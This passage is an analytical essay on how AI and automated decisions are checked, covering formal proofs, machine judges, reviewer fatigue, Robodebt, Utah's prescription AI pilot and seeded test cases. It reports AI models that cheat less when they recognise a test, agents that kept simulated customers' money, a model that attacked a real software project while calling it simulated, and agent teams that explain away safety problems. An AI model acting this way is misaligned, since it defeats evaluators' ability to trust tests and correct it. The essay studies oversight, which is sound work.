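Some programs can be mathematically proven to do what they should. A specification states precisely what the program must do. A model searches for a proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input, and a simple proof checker verifies each step. Nobody has to judge the proof or trust the model that wrote it, because the checker rejects invalid steps however persuasive they look.

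Formal proofs about software used to require years of expert work, which made them too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with Anthropic and a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project built on fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input, while random testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, since even a 20-byte file has about 10⁴⁸ possible versions.

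EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show 239 test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out a large class of attacks, but they don't show that the libraries produce the right output, since an image library could return a blank picture for every file without ever crashing.

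A person therefore still has to judge whether the specification matches what people meant, though this can take very little work. When Anthropic had Claude write a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude agents wrote everything else in eleven days, including the many intermediate statements. A mistake in one of those could have made the proof fail, but it could not have made the checker accept a false theorem. A mathematician can find out what Claude proved by reading the one line and the definitions it uses.

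The rules of a benefits system would need a much longer specification, and mistakes in it would be harder to see. Suppose the law tests a claimant's income after rent, but the specification tests income before rent. A model could prove that the software follows the specification on every possible claim, and the software would still refuse people who qualify. So somebody who knows the law has to read the specification line by line, though an agency only has to do this once, not for every claim.

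Proof can't help with most of the decisions deployers worry about. It can show that a program calculates a payment correctly from the recorded income, but not that the claimant reported that income honestly. It also can't show that a parole decision is correct, because there is no specification of which prisoners deserve parole.

### How much human work a machine judge saves

Where proof isn't available, the deployer has to find out how often its machine judge is wrong, which requires some cases with known answers. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, it can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

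The calculation starts from a sensible procedure. The judge grades a huge number of decisions, people label a random sample of them, and the deployer uses the sample to correct the judge's average. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge's verdicts cost nothing, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls from *n* to

*n* × (1 − *ρ*²)

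Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases right, and the judge's verdicts are also right in 900. The judge's 100 mistakes do the least damage if they are all rejections of correct decisions. The judge then catches all 100 of the model's errors, but only half of its 200 rejections are justified. In this best case, *ρ*² is 0.44, and a deployer that would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 560. If the model and the judge are both right 99% of the time, the deployer needs about 505 in the best case. In the worst case, the judge's 100 mistakes are to approve all of the model's errors, so it approves everything and saves no work.

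A more accurate judge can save much more, but a deployer that has one should ask why the judge isn't making the decisions. It may be too slow or expensive to use on every case, or it may use information that arrived after the decision. These are good reasons, but they apply less often to the most capable models, because a deployer that already uses the best model has no better one to grade it.

The limit depends on people labeling a random sample. In the best case just described, the deployer could save far more by having people label only the decisions that the judge rejected, since all the others are correct. But the deployer can't know this without checking some of the decisions that the judge accepted, and any mistake that persuaded the judge would be among them.

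### Judges that share the machine's mistakes

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness if the judge fails on the same cases as the model. In the invented figures below, a model and a judge each get 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases right.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions the judge approves | 10 | 60 |
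| Correct decisions the judge rejects | 90 | 40 |
| Cases where judge and model agree | 82% | 92% |

The judge in the right-hand column misses six times as many errors, but a manager who looked only at the agreement rate would prefer it. Its figures resemble those of a human reviewer who rubber-stamps decisions, although this judge may have examined every file carefully.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. They found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. This isn't surprising, since companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. A judge from a different company is probably better than a second copy of the model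 being judged, but the deployer should still test how many mistakes the judge shares with that model.

More machine reviewers may not help either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No software could do both on the test data, because 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else were discharged at $500 each, the average would be at least $1,445 per patient.

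The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's. The share of cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 points lower with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of any model, so an operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent.

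Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. The agents tended to stay within their own part of the project. Compared with an agent working alone, they were less likely to test the finished software on patients and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they saw.

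The arrangement that worked best made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. This suggests that the reviewers had mostly lacked responsibility for the result rather than the ability to see the problem. Part of the evidence about who checked what comes from a machine judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the agents' records and labelled their behaviour. Because the goals conflicted, the single agent's choice could be used for comparison but not treated as the correct answer.

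### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a machine behaves in a test as it does at work. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on the same work, concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

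A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. It may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real, like the vending agents that kept simulated customers' money. A deployer that sees a 5% rate of misconduct in a test can't tell from that number alone whether the real rate is higher or lower.

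peralice measured the effect for one kind of cheating. When a line at the start of the task told Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. For the newer model, a test that it recognised could therefore understate the problem by a factor of five. The result comes from one environment in which the model was known to cheat, and peralice tested only this line, the most telling of the changes in an earlier post. The effect may be much smaller with other tasks or other wording.

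*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other research with mixed results. In some experiments, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, while in others it hardly changed the answers of openly available models. These findings are compatible if some models act on their suspicions and others only mention them. Some models may also act on a suspicion they never mention, which a judge that reads their reasoning would miss.

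Anthropic tried to look inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. According to cheema's forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's safety report found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that this awareness had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A machine judge assigned the scores behind the 43% figure. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers know that the test results are doubtful but not how to adjust them.

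One outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That is reasonable when a model has behaved well, since good behaviour is weak evidence if the model suspects it is being observed. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. They had studied an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

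## How delegated decisions lose their checks over time

A deployer that has found a good way to check its system has to keep paying for the checks, which seem more pointless the better the system works.

### What a review is worth

Suppose an insurer's software decides claims and a reviewer looks at every decision. On average, each review saves the insurer

error rate × catch rate × loss per error

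and it pays for itself as long as this comes to more than the review costs. (The formula ignores correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, which would make review worth less.) If 2% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer catches half of them and each error costs $500, a review is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5. A review that costs $4 is then worth having. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the same review is worth only $1.25, and a sensible manager drops it.

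On those numbers the manager is right, because a $4 review saves only $1.25. But the insurer knows the error rate only because its reviewers were finding errors. Once they are gone, a hospital might change its billing codes and push the rate up to 4%. A review would then be worth $10, but the insurer would still be using the old figure of 0.5%.

The estimate can also go wrong while the reviewers are still there. An insurer sees how many decisions they correct, and has to guess how many they miss. Reviewers who have stopped paying attention can produce the same number of corrections as reviewers who have little left to correct:

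| | Software has improved | Reviewers have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 12.5% |
| Share of decisions corrected | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Value of a review | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Cost of errors per decision, without review | $2.50 | $10 |

Dropping the $4 review saves money in both columns. But in the right-hand column, the system and the reviewers are both bad, and the insurer will probably conclude that its software works well.

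The formula also includes only the insurer's own loss. If a wrongly refused claim costs the patient $500 but costs the insurer an average of $50 in appeals and lost customers, a review at the original error rate is worth 50 cents to the insurer. The insurer would never have started a $4 review, even though the review would save patients more than it cost. A legal duty to review can override this calculation, but the EU has postponed its main review requirement until at least December 2027.

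### Attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Engineers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Experiments had already shown that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

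A reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim will come across a wrong decision about every two and a half hours if the error rate is 2%, and about every ten hours if it is 0.5%. This problem develops over time and gets worse as the machine improves, unlike automation bias, which can mislead a reviewer on the first morning.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent that writes software may ask permission for each command it runs. The user mostly wants the work finished but is also supposed to judge whether each command is safe, which can mean keeping track of a long plan and everything the agent has done so far. After enough of these prompts, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem usually called approval fatigue.

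The most direct measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are presumably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users review them poorly. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier that reviews each command before the agent runs it blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It would have allowed 6 that testers refused.

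Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The difference suggests fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner, and would probably have approved the command at any point. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Even so, fatigue can only be part of the problem, because fresh reviewers refused the command only about 17% of the time.

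Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping, so its figures deserve some caution. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

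Approvals from tired reviewers can do further damage if developers train models on them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which an inattentive user approves a plan because the summary sounds confident, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training produces more plans that are easy to skim. DWP's clerks could affect its advances model in much the same way, because their verdicts became the model's training data. Mitchell and colleagues haven't observed this loop in a deployed agent, but the study in which training made wrong answers more persuasive suggests it could happen.

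One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise as it works. This seems right for someone who has to approve hundreds of steps, but it is less convincing for someone who lets the agent finish and then tests the result.

### Approving less and interrupting more

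Experienced users of Claude Code do hand over more of the work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

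Anthropic's explanation is that people learn to target their checks better. A beginner who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because the agent can't do anything without permission. An experienced user lets it work, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a Claude Code mode that shows the user a whole plan for approval before the agent begins. Users reject 39% of such plans but only 3% of requests to run a single command, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. If the August experiment is any guide, a user who stops reviewing single commands loses little protection.

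The less reassuring explanation is that users have mostly stopped checking, and the extra interruptions don't make up for it. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If the shares are similar for experienced users, they correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more to correct. Among Anthropic's business customers, who build their own agents on its models, a person was involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

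The users with the most sessions may also differ from those with the fewest in other ways. Anthropic's data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it published in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted the agent from the start. The default settings matter too, because the product asks the user to approve every action until the user changes them.

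To tell the two explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know what share of the agent's serious mistakes users stop in time, including mistakes nobody noticed when they happened. It could follow the same users from their first sessions to later ones and compare similar tasks. If users stopped a larger share of the mistakes after moving to automatic approval, their checking would have become better targeted. If they interrupted more often but prevented less of the damage, they would have become less protected. Randomly assigning experienced users to either step-by-step or automatic approval would make the comparison more reliable.

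The August experiment doesn't settle this, because it tested people's answers to prompts, not their ability to notice trouble while watching. Figures from Anthropic's staff don't settle it either. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this if the agent had become better and needed less help. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that looked like a success to both the user and the model would have improved the figures.

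### Skill

An attentive reviewer can still miss an error if they no longer know how to do the work. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

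The study, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, drew a lot of attention because it used data from real patients. But it was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations.

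The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they had managed with no AI at all. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises the detection rate, so something else may have lowered all the figures, such as a change in patients or workload. Doctors who expect the software to mark growths may also search less carefully, whether it is on or off. That would be a habit rather than a lost skill, and a hospital might be able to correct it fairly quickly.

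A follow-up study could settle the question by randomly assigning some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it for a year, then having both groups examine similar patients unassisted. A similar experiment is easier to run with people who are learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software developers complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need.

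The quiz came right after the task, so the study can't show whether the difference lasts. It does support a worry Bainbridge raised in 1983. The operators of her time could supervise automatic plants because they had once run them by hand, and she expected later generations to lack that experience. The Allegheny call workers who recognized their tool's errors had also learned the job before the tool existed. A deployer could therefore have excellent reviewers for a decade and then lose them to retirement, with nobody trained to replace them.

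### Cigna's bulk denials

Software can also produce decisions much faster than a deployer hires people to check them. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx that checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted as justifying the procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to be refused as medically unnecessary.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a ProPublica investigation (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), found that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month.

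Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. But patients could still be billed. Cigna had estimated in 2014 that only about 5% of them would appeal, so hardly any of the wrong refusals would have shown up as errors or cost the company anything.

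Cigna kept its human check on paper. A doctor still signed every refusal, and under many states' laws, doctors were already expected to make such decisions. RealPage's auto-accept option, by contrast, openly let landlords stop approving each rent.

Several states have since passed stricter laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent judgement.

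These laws would clearly rule out signing 50 refusals at once. They would do less to stop an insurer whose doctors open each file for 20 seconds, because they set no minimum time and no limit on the number of cases per doctor. A regulator could work out the average time from the insurer's computer logs, as the journalists did from internal documents, and an average of 1.2 seconds would show that nobody read the files. An average of 20 seconds is harder to judge, because it might be plenty of time for a duplicate bill but far too little for a dispute about cancer treatment.

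### Robodebt

Australia went further and removed the staff who did the checking. Its welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients reported with their tax records. When the figures disagreed, an officer used to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. Officers handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, software sent up to 20,000 letters a week asking recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves.

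If a recipient didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the software took the annual income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their $26,000 income averages $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The software would therefore count $1,000 of income in every fortnight for which they had reported none, and calculate that they had to repay the benefits.

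Officers had sometimes averaged income before, but they could see from a payslip if the average was wrong. HMRC made a similar mistake when it postponed the payroll check on its Child Benefit cases. In both countries, officials cut or postponed the step that used independent information.

The scheme ran until November 2019, although several people had noticed that it was unlawful. Departmental lawyers doubted the legality of averaging as early as 2014. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. An appeal would have led to a public decision that might have bound it in other cases, whereas the unpublished rulings cancelled only the debts of the people who had complained.

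In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

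The error rate was very high, so a review would have been worth a great deal under the deployer's formula. But a wrong debt cost the recipient money and brought the government money, at least until the courts intervened. The people running the scheme had good information that it was wrong, but for years they had little reason to act on it, so the failure can't be blamed on tired or unskilled reviewers.

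### Utah's planned withdrawal

Utah is trying to withdraw human review deliberately and in stages. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with a company called Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The AI confirms the patient's identity and current medicine, asks about side effects and other drugs, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe anything new, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check its decisions in three phases:

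| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase with weaker review, in which the company checks a 10% sample. Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in the first phase, so doctors were approving every prescription.

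Keeping a permanent sample, as in the third phase, is better than dropping review, as the insurer does. It costs at most a tenth as much as full review and still provides an estimate of the error rate. But it will be slow to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10, and the doctor still has to recognise the mistake.

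The first phase is also small. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The next phase begins after a fixed number of patients, and the schedule doesn't specify how often the doctors must have agreed with the AI by then. The state can, however, end the agreement at any time.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This count is generous because one doctor's approval outweighs the other's doubt. The doctors also work with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

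Doctors agreed with only 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew, and considered the rest too cautious. Fierce Healthcare quotes one of the company's founders saying it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well be good for patients, who can be harmed if they run out of medicine. But the additional approvals would be the borderline cases, and the early results would come from a more cautious version of the AI than the one in use. The state would have good reason to restart the count after any such change.

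In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board argued in its letter that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Board, 2026). It also complained that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied, correctly, that a doctor was reviewing every refill, but in the third phase a doctor would no longer do so. Doctronic's proposal argues more convincingly that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI should be compared with a busy doctor's quick signature, and it could be safer because it asks eight sets of questions.

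About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The state has approved other pilots without waiting for that evidence. The company Legion is allowed to renew some psychiatric medicines, also with a doctor reviewing the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It was one of three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

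Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, had warned about this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the medicines in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but observes that people agree to one use of AI and soon find much more of it in healthcare than they intended. Each approval in Utah may be reasonable by itself, but the Doctronic agreement reassured people partly by ruling out new prescriptions, and nine months later the state was allowing another company to write them.

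### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future through many ordinary decisions to let AI do more, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and has to keep enough of them reasonably content. Voting and consumer choice help as well, but the researchers think these depend more than we realise on people being able to withdraw their labour. If AI can do nearly all the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them.

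They support this with the example of countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that can fund itself by selling oil relies less on its citizens' taxes and is often less accountable. An AI economy might have the same effect nearly everywhere. The institutions would also influence one another. Companies that run mostly on AI could use their wealth to lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that relied on those companies for revenue would find it hard to refuse.

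Competition makes it difficult for anyone to hold back from automating. If the insurer in the example keeps its $4 review after its rivals have dropped theirs, it has higher costs and no benefit it can show its customers. The same applies to a country that insists on human officials while its neighbours automate. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become irreversible, and could eventually be as bad for humanity as a violent takeover.

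When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this failure was plausible if developers could make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. People would then have AI advisers at least as capable as the systems running the economy, and could ask these advisers whether humans were losing control and what to do about it. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. Shulman made much the same objection to Christiano, arguing that people with well-behaved AI would use it to repair the damage.

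It is also uncertain whether people who lose their jobs would lose power. Retired people do no paid work, yet in many democracies they own a large share of the wealth and governments are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. If people still own the companies and elect the governments when AI takes over the work, they might keep control of both.

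Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have never had to defend their pensions alone. The officials who pay them and the police who protect their property are people, most of whom also expect to retire. Norway's experience would be a poor guide for a country where machines did those jobs. Good advisers don't fully solve the problem of competition either, because an adviser could correctly tell each company that everyone would be better off if they all slowed down, but that slowing down alone would ruin it. People have solved some problems of this kind with laws and treaties, but the governments that made them still needed workers and taxpayers.

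## Designing checks that can be tested

An insurer that counts its reviewers' corrections still doesn't know how many errors they missed. The simplest way to find out is to plant errors in the cases they review and count how many they catch.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, slipped into a reviewer's normal work to measure the catch rate. The established example is threat image projection, used at many airports, in which software occasionally adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image. The system records each fake as a hit or a miss, and in the EU a screener whose hit rate falls below a threshold has to do extra training.

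Fake bombs appear in about 1% to 4% of bags, far more often than real ones. Airports add them partly to keep screeners alert, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) examined whether screeners' scores on fake threat images reflect how well they find real threats. The data covered four years at one European airport, with 1.2 million fake images and 728 screeners. They also included 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the fakes. An employer can therefore use seeded cases to compare reviewers or follow them over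 time, but the catch rate on those cases is probably higher than the rate on real ones.

Few other checks on reviewers have evidence this good, but it comes from a single airport, and everyone agrees on whether a bag contains a gun. Planted cases can test reviewers only when the right answer is known. A benefits office can plant a claim with a forged payslip, but a parole board can't create a similar test because no one can be certain that a prisoner deserves release.

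A screener's score also depends on luck, since some fakes are harder to see than others. Psychologists describe this with a figure called reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before an employer acts against an individual. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

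*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

so going from 100 fakes to 200 raises it from 0.7 to about 0.82. An office that only wants its overall catch rate can pool its clerks. If they catch 80% of 500 planted errors between them, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. For one clerk with 25 planted errors it is about 16 points, so a manager who ranked clerks on 25 cases each would mostly be ranking their luck.

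The fakes have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that about one fake in six lay at an odd angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. Without such clues, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would have risen only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%. In a benefits office, the giveaway might be an employer that doesn't exist, so editing copies of old claims is safer than inventing new ones. The office also needs fresh cases. The airport's average hit rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the pictures.

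A more serious gap in the airport data is that the system didn't record false alarms separately, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. The override formula needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which means an office has to plant correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

Seeded cases also contain only the errors that somebody thought of. Allegheny County would probably not have planted false zeros before it knew that its queries were producing them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about software security, proposes testing for this problem by dividing the share of the machine's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses. If clerks miss 50% of the machine's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and their score on seeded cases is a poor guide to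 their performance on real cases.

Planting test cases mostly takes staff time. If 3% of a clerk's cases are planted, the office loses about 3% of the clerk's output, plus the time it takes to prepare the cases. Someone also has to stop a planted claim from triggering a payment or an inquiry into a real person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends regular "anomaly injections" in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), provided that they don't affect individuals or make operators' work worse.

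### Judgement before verdict

Another check is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's, so that the machine's influence can be measured. Suppose clerks receive 100 seeded cases in which the machine's recommendation is wrong. Their first judgement is right in 70 cases, but after they see the recommendation, only 45 of their final decisions are right. The clerks know the work fairly well, but seeing the recommendation leads them to abandon correct answers. If the office had recorded only the final decisions, it might have concluded that the clerks didn't know the benefit rules and sent them on a course.

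The evidence that this also improves decisions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that designs that make people think before they accept an answer reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in simple one-off tasks. But three such designs failed in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Users also tend to dislike such designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a finding that people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome.

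The machine also saves no time if reviewers must decide every case from scratch before seeing its result. An office could reduce the extra work by asking for a first judgement in only a random tenth of cases. DWP goes further for benefit advances and never shows clerks the score. Neither approach gives the reviewer any new information. If HMRC had asked its temporary staff for a judgement first, they would have based it on the same flight data.

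### Override rates, review time and practice

Deployers can easily record how often reviewers override the machine and how long they take. An override rate means little alone, but seeded cases and audits make it useful. With a machine of accuracy *a*, a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, reviewers should override a share

*c*(1 − *a*) + *fa*

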